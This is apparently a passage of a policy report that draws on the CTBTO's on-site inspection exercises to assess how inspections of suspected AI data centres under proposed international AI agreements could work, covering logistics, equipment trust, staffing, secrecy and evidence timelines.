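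One participant at the workshop suggested using drones for infrared surveys. The inspectors could bring the drones themselves, so they would not depend on the host's helicopters. They would still need the host's consent for infrared flights.

### Power and communications

In Kazakhstan, impure local diesel cut off the camp's electricity. By 2012 the plan was to put the generators and backup power supplies at one central point, which makes them easier to maintain but would not protect them from impure fuel. The team could test a sample of local fuel before relying on it, or bring filters.

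A team without communications cannot work safely or ask Vienna for help. Abushady reviewed the communications at the workshop and found that they had improved notably since the first field exercise in 1999 but were still not a complete solution. The plan used satellite links to Vienna and radios in the field, with satellite telephones and shortwave radio as backups. According to Kimball, the preparations for Jordan included checking that the host could not listen in.

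At the point of entry, inspectors can use only what they have carried off the aircraft. Christov, another speaker, therefore recommended light, simple equipment for voice and data. He also wanted the member states to approve types of communication system rather than particular models. Telephones change much faster than governments can update an agreed list, so a list of models could force inspectors to carry obsolete equipment that nobody could repair.

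The bases have also become more comfortable. The inspectors lived in tents in Kazakhstan, slept in a hotel in Jordan and worked from the town of Swakopmund in Namibia. A base in a town is safer and cheaper, and a real inspection team might be able to use one. But neither of the later exercises tested whether the CTBTO could support a team in a remote place without a hotel. In 2012 the participants found separate sleeping quarters impractical, and the logistics specialists worried about how night shifts would work.

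### Health and safety

Health and safety was the other main weakness in 2012, three years after experts had made it a priority. Nobody served as health and safety officer during the September exercise, although participants were putting up tents, moving containers and laying power cables. The workshop recommended that every team include trained paramedics. Each paramedic would take one of the team's 40 places, leaving fewer for specialists to search the area.

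For Namibia, Summers and Bramnik planned standby ambulances, paramedics and security guards, arranged with the Namibian authorities. A real team might have to rely on the host for an ambulance or a hospital. If none were available near the inspection area, the team leader would have to choose between sending people out without medical cover and losing time.

Medical preparation could also delay the launch. In 2008 the staff arranged medical checks and vaccinations in advance, and in April 2012 they only simulated the vaccinations. Some countries require proof of vaccination against yellow fever, and a certificate becomes valid only ten days after the injection, so an inspector who was not already vaccinated could not meet that requirement within six days. The CTBTO would have to keep everyone on its roster vaccinated for every region where an inspection might take place.

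### Data and the field laboratory

In 2008 the inspectors had no central data system at their base. By September 2012 they had one, with a receiving area for new data and a working area for analysis, but they tried only some of its functions and simulated the transfers. Each radiation instrument had its own software, and no common program covered particles, gases and laboratory records.

The laboratory also limits the speed of the search. In Jordan it handled between five and six samples and readings a day. At the 2012 workshop, Haas, an American expert, had discussed three ways to speed up the work: analysing several samples at once, preparing each one more quickly, or collecting smaller ones. The last two make it easier to miss a weak trace of radioactivity. A team could accept that risk early on, while ruling out many places, and then use the slower method at the most promising ones.

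The organization has made progress in moving data from the field. For 2026, Summers and Bramnik list seismic stations that can transmit their recordings. With these, inspectors should no longer need to drive to each station to collect the data, which could free several field teams for other work. But data handling has remained a concern. A fellowship paper comparing the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan recommends better logistics and data integration, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

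### Finding 40 trained people

The CTBTO keeps a database of trained inspectors and their contact details. In April 2012 the staff found that the database lacked the information they needed for visas. They also wanted inspectors to sign contracts before any request arrived, and asked for enough telephone lines to call everybody. Without these preparations, the staff would spend the first days of a launch on paperwork.

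The roster has to be much larger than the team. In 2009 the Commission aimed for 100 surrogate inspectors. If half of them were free to travel at once, the CTBTO could fill the team's 40 places but would have only ten replacements. It would also have to exclude citizens of the host and requesting states and find the right mix of skills. In Jordan, ten of the 40 inspectors worked on radioactivity alone, so a roster with plenty of geologists could still be short of people who can run the laboratory.

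Trained people also drop out. At the 2012 workshop, the visual observation group warned that many of its recently trained members might not be available for the exercise in Jordan two years later. New people would need training, which the staff could not always provide because some instruments arrived late.

The 2013 build-up exercise was partly meant to solve this problem. The planners scheduled twelve days of fieldwork at a military site in Hungary, from 26 May to 7 June, to practise the search logic and the flow of data. They expected some participants to see certain instruments for the first time there and learn on the spot. The inspectors were to collect soil gas but not analyse it, because the analysis equipment would not be ready. The staff also had to write or update 17 procedures, eight sets of work instructions and two manuals within about seven months.

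Splitting the rehearsal into parts let the staff find the faulty equipment list more than two years before the exercise in Jordan. But it makes problems that build up from one phase to the next harder to find. An inspector who had packed overnight, flown for a day and spent another 12 hours checking containers might make mistakes that a rested participant would avoid.

The departure was also unrealistically short. The participants had only five or six hours for it, while the treaty gives the team 24 hours for the preliminary findings alone. Afterwards the workshop asked for guidance on exactly when an inspection ends. Such guidance would have made clear whether the two sides in Jordan signed their findings on time.

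### From Sri Lanka to Namibia

In July 2023 the CTBTO announced that the third large exercise would take place in Sri Lanka in 2025. CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* mentions more than 180 participants and about 120 tonnes of equipment. The organization had looked for a large, fairly remote area with moderate hills and local logistical support, in a country whose government strongly supported the treaty.

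In January 2025, Sri Lanka was still preparing to host the exercise, which its Ministry of Defence expected to bring in more than 10 million euros that year (*Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise*, 2025). By its science conference in September, the CTBTO was planning to hold the exercise in Namibia instead, and it formally confirmed this on 24 November (CTBTO, 2025). Neither the CTBTO nor the Sri Lankan government seems to have explained the change publicly. A Namibian official told The Villager that her cabinet's approval had followed "a long process of negotiations".

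The move shows how much these exercises depend on the host country, which can earn money and prestige from the event but can apparently drop out without penalty. The CTBTO can then look for another venue. In a real inspection, the inspected country could not drop out and the CTBTO could not go elsewhere, even if the area were steep, wet or far from any useful airport.

### Twelve years without a large exercise

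The change of venue accounts for only about one of the twelve years between the exercises in Jordan and Namibia. The CTBTO's announcements do not explain the rest, but cost and workload probably contributed. Preparing for the exercise in Kazakhstan had kept about a third of the staff busy for half a year. In the meantime the organization held smaller exercises. Its programme for 2023 included four weeks of field training at Bruckneudorf in Austria and a tabletop exercise for senior managers.

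Smaller exercises can maintain individual skills, but participants at the 2012 workshop warned that capabilities can decline if nobody tests them regularly. By then, four years after the exercise in Kazakhstan, the field laboratory already needed repairs, one of the servers for aftershock data was broken and some handheld radiation detectors were out of date. Idle storage probably also caused the detector failures in Jordan. Over twelve years, equipment can also become incompatible with newer software, and manufacturers may stop making spare parts.

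People are harder to replace than instruments. Somebody who joined the roster at 50 and worked in Jordan would have been over 60 by the Namibia exercise. The division's leadership has kept some experience, since Oleg Rozhkov, who directed it in 2012 and 2014, also directs it in 2026. The organization evidently saw a risk of losing experience at lower levels, because one aim of the Namibia exercise was to check that older capabilities had survived.

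The signatory states have frozen the Commission's budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. The Commission may struggle to afford a full-scale exercise every few years, and another long gap is possible. A timed flight with one set of containers would cost far less and would test a step that the large exercises have left out.

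## Which of these problems would an inspection of a suspected AI facility also face?

An AI inspection would face the same difficulties with staffing, approved equipment and access as a test-ban inspection, and some would be worse. A large AI site would usually be easier to find than the site of a nuclear test. A data centre's buildings and chips last much longer than radioactive gas, but its digital records may be lost within minutes. No international agreement yet gives inspectors the right to enter a suspected AI site, so these comparisons rest on proposals and on inference from the nuclear case.

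### What inspectors would have to establish

Most proposals for AI agreements limit the computing a developer may use to train a model, as a proxy for how dangerous the model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adopts this limit because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to use a more direct rule.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to postpone the creation of superhuman AI, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip,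 outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. States must check that declared models were developed as claimed, that these models have the required properties, that operators can account for all use of known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. A challenge inspection would mostly serve the last two tasks, so inspectors at a suspected site would check whether it holds undeclared chips and whether anyone has used its chips to train a prohibited model.

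Inspectors can answer the question about chips by looking and counting, but the question about training concerns past calculations, which leave no physical trace comparable to the cavity or gas from an underground nuclear explosion. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

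What inspectors must establish depends on the wording of the agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a hidden cluster of 17 H100s is itself a violation, so inspectors would not need to find out what it had computed. At a declared site, where the chips are legal, they would have to investigate the computing.

The AI proposals draw little on the test-ban exercises. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention and cite the test-ban treaty only as a precedent for using national intelligence. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, borrow the test-ban system's design, in which a permanent network does most of the monitoring and inspectors follow up on anomalies. They do not discuss the exercises. Baker and Harack, with their colleagues, concentrate on chips, monitoring devices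 and staff, and do not seem to use the exercises either.

### Finding the place: easier for large sites, harder for small ones

In Jordan the inspectors spent much of their time ruling places out. Inspecting a large data centre would not require such a search. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and could fit into roughly 2,000 square metres. If floor space grows in proportion to power, a 100-megawatt site covers about 20,000 square metres, one fifty-thousandth of the largest area a test-ban inspection may cover.

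Satellites can find sites of this size because the chips give off so much heat. They become less useful as the site shrinks.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling equipment, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
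| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. The study's image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. But the study did not cover deliberate hiding, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined actor might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

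Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. At about one kilowatt each, a million chips would be enough for ten 100-megawatt sites.

A government might suspect that there is a small AI cluster somewhere in a city without knowing which building it is in. Finding it would be harder than the searches in the exercises, because thousands of ordinary buildings use the same amount of power and there would be no signal like an aftershock to locate the right one. The search would depend on tips, sales records and interviews. Inspectors looking for prohibited research would have even less evidence, because AI research needs relatively few chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out.

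### Getting there: less to carry, but less time

The large exercises did not test the six-day limit for arrival, because their equipment travelled in advance. A team inspecting an AI facility would probably need far less equipment, perhaps a few hundred kilograms of instruments and computers, compared with the 150 tonnes that went to Namibia. It would have no use for helicopters, drilling rigs or seismometers. Large data centres need roads, power lines and staff, so inspectors could usually sleep in a hotel and buy food locally.

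But the other steps would be much the same. Somebody would still have to call the inspectors, check their passports and visas, book or charter a flight, clear the instruments through customs and arrange transport to the site. In the April 2012 launch exercise, the staff had trouble with this kind of paperwork.

Scher and colleagues would also allow much less time, requiring the host to open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. A flight between continents can take half that time, so the deadline seems realistic only if inspectors already live in or near the country. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The draft treaty would place inspectors at declared data centres, and some of them could move to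 a suspected site at short notice.

The vote could delay an inspection more than the journey. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the council that approves inspections must agree by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of itself, whereas a host cannot block a test-ban inspection on its own. *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, another version of the same text, requires only a majority. Neither version sets a deadline for the vote. Before the vote, a state that asked for an explanation might have to wait up to five days for an answer.

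Andersson Sundén and colleagues doubt that states will accuse a suspect that has a powerful ally. They would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. No state would then have to make an accusation, but the alarm would have to be reliable. If a network monitored 1,000 large sites and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of them each year, it would trigger 20 unnecessary inspections a year.

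### How long evidence lasts: physical traces keep, records may not

Physics determines how fast the evidence of a nuclear test fades. A host can delay the inspectors, but it cannot make xenon decay faster. How long AI evidence lasts depends much more on what people do. Buildings, transformers and cooling plants stay in place for years, and chip sellers and the power company have their own records of what the site bought and used, but the files inside the data centre last only as long as somebody keeps them.

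The host can also preserve files, which gives negotiators an option they lack with radioactive gas. An AI agreement could require operators to keep their computing logs for a fixed period and to copy them to a sealed store as soon as they learn of an inspection request. If the copy was missing, the inspectors could report a breach even if they never found out what the site had computed.

Inspectors could also collect evidence before any suspicion arises. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on a data centre's external connection. It would record the time and a hash of all the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator might later have to show that its declared work matches these codes. Inspectors would have a record that nobody could secretly change, without having read the traffic. The method works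 only where the device is installed, so it would not help at a hidden site.

### Equipment both sides trust: harder

Broken seals and mismatched packing lists delayed the test-ban team in Kazakhstan, even though the treaty specifies which techniques inspectors may use. An inspection of an AI facility would start without any agreed list of techniques. According to Baker and colleagues, many of the tools states would want have not yet been built or stress-tested.

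Trust in the equipment is also harder to establish. A host can confirm fairly quickly that a seismometer only measures vibrations. If an inspector wants to connect a device to a network full of valuable models, the host will worry that the device might copy them or leave harmful software behind. The inspectors, in turn, will worry that the host's own meters and screens might show false readings. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that both sides have examined in advance. The test-ban timetable leaves about 12 hours for checking equipment, which would be enough to compare serial numbers but not to examine the software.

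Some useful inspection work needs little technology. Inspectors could count servers, photograph labels, measure the electricity supply from outside and interview employees. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff. Baker and colleagues think interviews would be fairly simple to introduce, but do not know how well employees would lie. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of methods, rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". It also cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits with hardware tests. The framework's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

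These two judgements are consistent, because a team could probably count the chips in a building today but lacks proven tools for finding out what they have been used for.

The list of approved tools for AI inspections would also go out of date sooner. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work. A specialist suggested that the CTBTO approve types of telephones and radios instead of particular models, and the same approach could help with AI inspection equipment.

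### Trained inspectors: harder

The CTBTO had to train people for years to fill 40 places, and some dropped out between exercises. An AI inspectorate might need smaller teams, because nobody has to search open country. If the council ordered 20 inspections a year in one country, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow, and each took ten people two working weeks, the total would be 2,000 working days, or about nine full-time jobs. The inspectorate could afford that many people but might not be able to recruit people with the right skills.

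Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI earn 500,000 to 3 million. They add that the chemical weapons organization loses experience because it limits staff to seven years of service. An AI agency that copied this rule would lose people to companies even faster.

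The blogger nacicankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the field of AI verification "still tiny" and short of both talent and money, and finds almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for treaties. This would matter a great deal if China and the United States were the main parties. In a dispute between them, the test-ban rule against inspectors from the host or the requesting state would exclude a large share of the world's AI experts. Scher and colleagues would instead let both sides approve the inspectors from lists drawn up beforehand. That would keep more experts available, but a host could reject the best ones when it agrees the lists.

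Electricians, network technicians, accountants and people experienced in recovering computer records could do much of the inspection team's work, so not everyone on it would have to be a leading AI researcher. The scarce specialists would be those who can tell from incomplete records whether a computing job was ordinary commercial work or part of a prohibited training run.

### Access to secrets: harder, because the evidence may be the secret

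In Kazakhstan and Jordan, the secrets the host claimed to protect were unrelated to the suspected explosion, so inspectors could still learn something useful from outside the closed sites. In a data centre, inspectors need to know about the model, the training data and the code, which are also what the company or the army most wants to protect.

The test-ban treaty limits how much ground a host may close to inspectors. That rule would work badly for AI facilities, because a single closed site of the maximum size could hold about 200 data centres of 100 megawatts each. An AI agreement would instead have to limit what inspectors may learn.

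Harack and colleagues argue that the conflict between openness and security depends partly on how specific the information is. If a method showed only whether a site had obeyed the rules, there might be no conflict. They propose a neutral data centre, checked by both sides, where a computer could test confidential records and release only the result. Building one would take years, so it could not help an inspection called next month.

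For counting chips, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a simpler compromise, in which inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. If the operator had tampered with 1 per cent of the servers, a team that examined 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. Sampling would not help if the prohibited equipment were in a room that the team did not know about.

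Companies are likely to resist inspections. According to the same proposal, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. Unlike most nuclear test sites, most data centres are private property. In the CTBTO's 2024 exercise in Hungary, the people playing the host used national rules on private property and offered several plausible explanations for the suspicious event, according to MacLeod and colleagues. An AI company could offer similar explanations, for example that it had rented the chips to customers and did not know what they had run.

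A refusal would also be hard to interpret. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his regime. An innocent AI company would have reasons to obstruct inspectors too.

### A 100-megawatt data centre on the nine-day schedule

If an AI treaty copied the test-ban timetable and one state requested an inspection of a 100-megawatt data centre in another, inspectors could start work as late as nine days after the request. The host would know about the request within six hours.

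By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the site could hold about 100,000 H100s. The remaining numbers are assumptions, chosen to give a rough idea of scale:

- There are eight chips in a server, so the site has 12,500 servers.
- Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and reaches 40 per cent of that in practice. The whole site then does 4 × 10¹⁹ per second.
- Two people need an hour to disconnect a server, take it to the loading dock and pack it.
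- A crew of 100 works eight hours a day.

The table shows what the site could do by each stage if it kept all its chips running, and how many servers the crew could remove if the site shut down instead. Both columns start from the request.

| Time since the request | Stage | Computing done, as a multiple of the 10²⁴ limit | Servers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | All member states have the request | 3.5 | 400 (3%) |
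| 4 days | The Council approves the inspection | 14 | 1,600 (13%) |
| 6 days | The team lands | 21 | 2,400 (19%) |
| 7½ days | The team reaches the site | 26 | 3,000 (24%) |
| 9 days | Work begins | 31 | 3,600 (29%) |

Most of the chips would still be there on day 9. If the site was undeclared, the inspectors would find about 71,000 chips where the draft treaty allows 16, a clear violation. A crew of about 350 people could empty the building in nine days, but at 40 servers to a lorry they would fill more than 300 lorries, which satellites or local witnesses might notice. The empty racks, the cooling plant and the electricity records would also still show the size of the site. Scher and colleagues would let officials watch the site and search departing vehicles during their 24-hour waiting period. This power would be much more important if a treaty allowed nine days.

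The inspectors would have a harder time if the site was legal and the suspicion concerned a prohibited training run. By day 9 the run might have finished and the operator might have moved or deleted the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and somebody could copy it elsewhere in less than half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

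Logs are bulkier. If every server produced one gigabyte a day, three months of logs would come to about 1,100 terabytes. Even if the host allowed it, inspectors would need more than ten days to copy them over the same connection. They would do better to choose samples or check the logs on site.

Even complete logs would have to be very accurate. Over three months, this site could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the operator could account for 95 per cent of them, the missing 5 per cent would be about 15 times the limit in the draft treaty. Ordinary faults, tests and idle time could easily cause a gap that large. The inspectors would therefore need other evidence, such as interviews or network traffic records, to judge whether the operator had been careless or dishonest.

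Faster travel would not solve this, because the site could reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, well within Scher and colleagues' 24 hours. Inspectors could discover such a run afterwards but could hardly interrupt it, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues' draft relies on continuous monitoring of declared sites. A higher limit would give inspectors much more time. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same site more than nine months to reach.

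If a treaty ordered the host to switch the chips off as soon as a request arrived, nine idle days would cost an innocent host about 43 million dollars, at an assumed rent of 2 dollars per chip per hour. That is several times the cost of the whole exercise in Namibia. A duty to preserve records would be much cheaper and would protect most of the same evidence.

### Is a data centre too different from a test site?

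A sceptic could say that the exercises offer few lessons for AI inspections. A test-ban team searches open country for traces of a single past explosion, mostly using techniques that deal with rock, gas and weather. An AI team would go to a known building where the work may still be going on, so it would not have to find the site, which is the hardest part of a test-ban inspection. Its own hardest task would be finding out what a computer has calculated, and the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan involved nothing comparable.

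The exercises offer no useful lessons on how to read computing logs. Somebody planning AI inspections also should not adopt the 25-day reporting period or the limit of 40 inspectors just because the treaty uses them, since those numbers suit a search of 1,000 square kilometres.

Still, several problems in the exercises would arise in any inspection where a foreign team arrives at short notice at a place its owner wants to protect. The team has to find trained people who can travel, ship its equipment, get it through the host's checks and negotiate access.

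Inspectors at an AI facility may also be investigating an activity that has already ended. If a training run finished last month, the model may no longer be on site, and the inspectors would have to reconstruct the run from the traces it left, as a test-ban team does with a suspected explosion.

An inspection of a suspected AI facility would face the same kinds of problems as the exercises, but to different degrees. Shipping would be easier for an AI team, but access would probably be harder, because the players in the exercises had no real secrets at stake.

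### What a first AI rehearsal would need

The first rehearsal of an AI inspection could be small. In October 1998, two years after the test-ban treaty opened for signature, American and Russian specialists rehearsed an inspection in a tabletop exercise in Snezhinsk, a Russian nuclear weapons town. One aim, according to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*, was to examine how an inspection team would work in an invented case. AI verification researchers have called for similar work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests exercises in which some participants try to get around the rules, and Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes.

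An AI rehearsal could be more realistic than any nuclear one, because the organizers could train a model on the site's machines instead of planting artificial evidence. They could set a low limit on training for the exercise, let the operator break or obey it, and not tell the inspectors which.

To test the problems that the nuclear exercises left open or found difficult, the rehearsal would have to include:

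- **A launch without warning.** The organizers would call people on the roster on a day they did not expect, and the team would travel with equipment that was already packed.
- **Clarification before the inspection.** The accused side would have to explain itself within a deadline. Open Nuclear Network notes that the test-ban treaty's own clarification procedure has had far less attention than its inspections.
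- **A working data centre with real secrets.** The operator's own lawyers and security staff should negotiate access, because actors have nothing to lose.
- **Devices that the host's experts have to approve.** The organizers should record how long this takes and which devices they reject.
- **An operator who may delay.** Within agreed limits, it could use every day the rules allow. Afterwards the organizers would compare what evidence existed on the first day with what the team found.
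- **A decision at the end.** People playing governments would read the report and vote on whether the host had broken the agreement.

The inspectors would also need freedom to make mistakes. *Remote Observation of Build Up Exercise 2024* (2025) describes how inspectors in the 2024 exercise in Hungary had "free play" to investigate as they liked while a control team introduced events. The same arrangement would suit an exercise at a data centre.

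The organizers should repeat the rehearsal, since a building and ten inspectors cost far less than a camp in the desert. If a company lent them one data centre for ten short trials, they could plant a violation in about half the trials, chosen at random, and count how often the team missed a violation and how often it accused an innocent operator. The CTBTO has never been able to measure either rate, because it has held only three large exercises in eighteen years.
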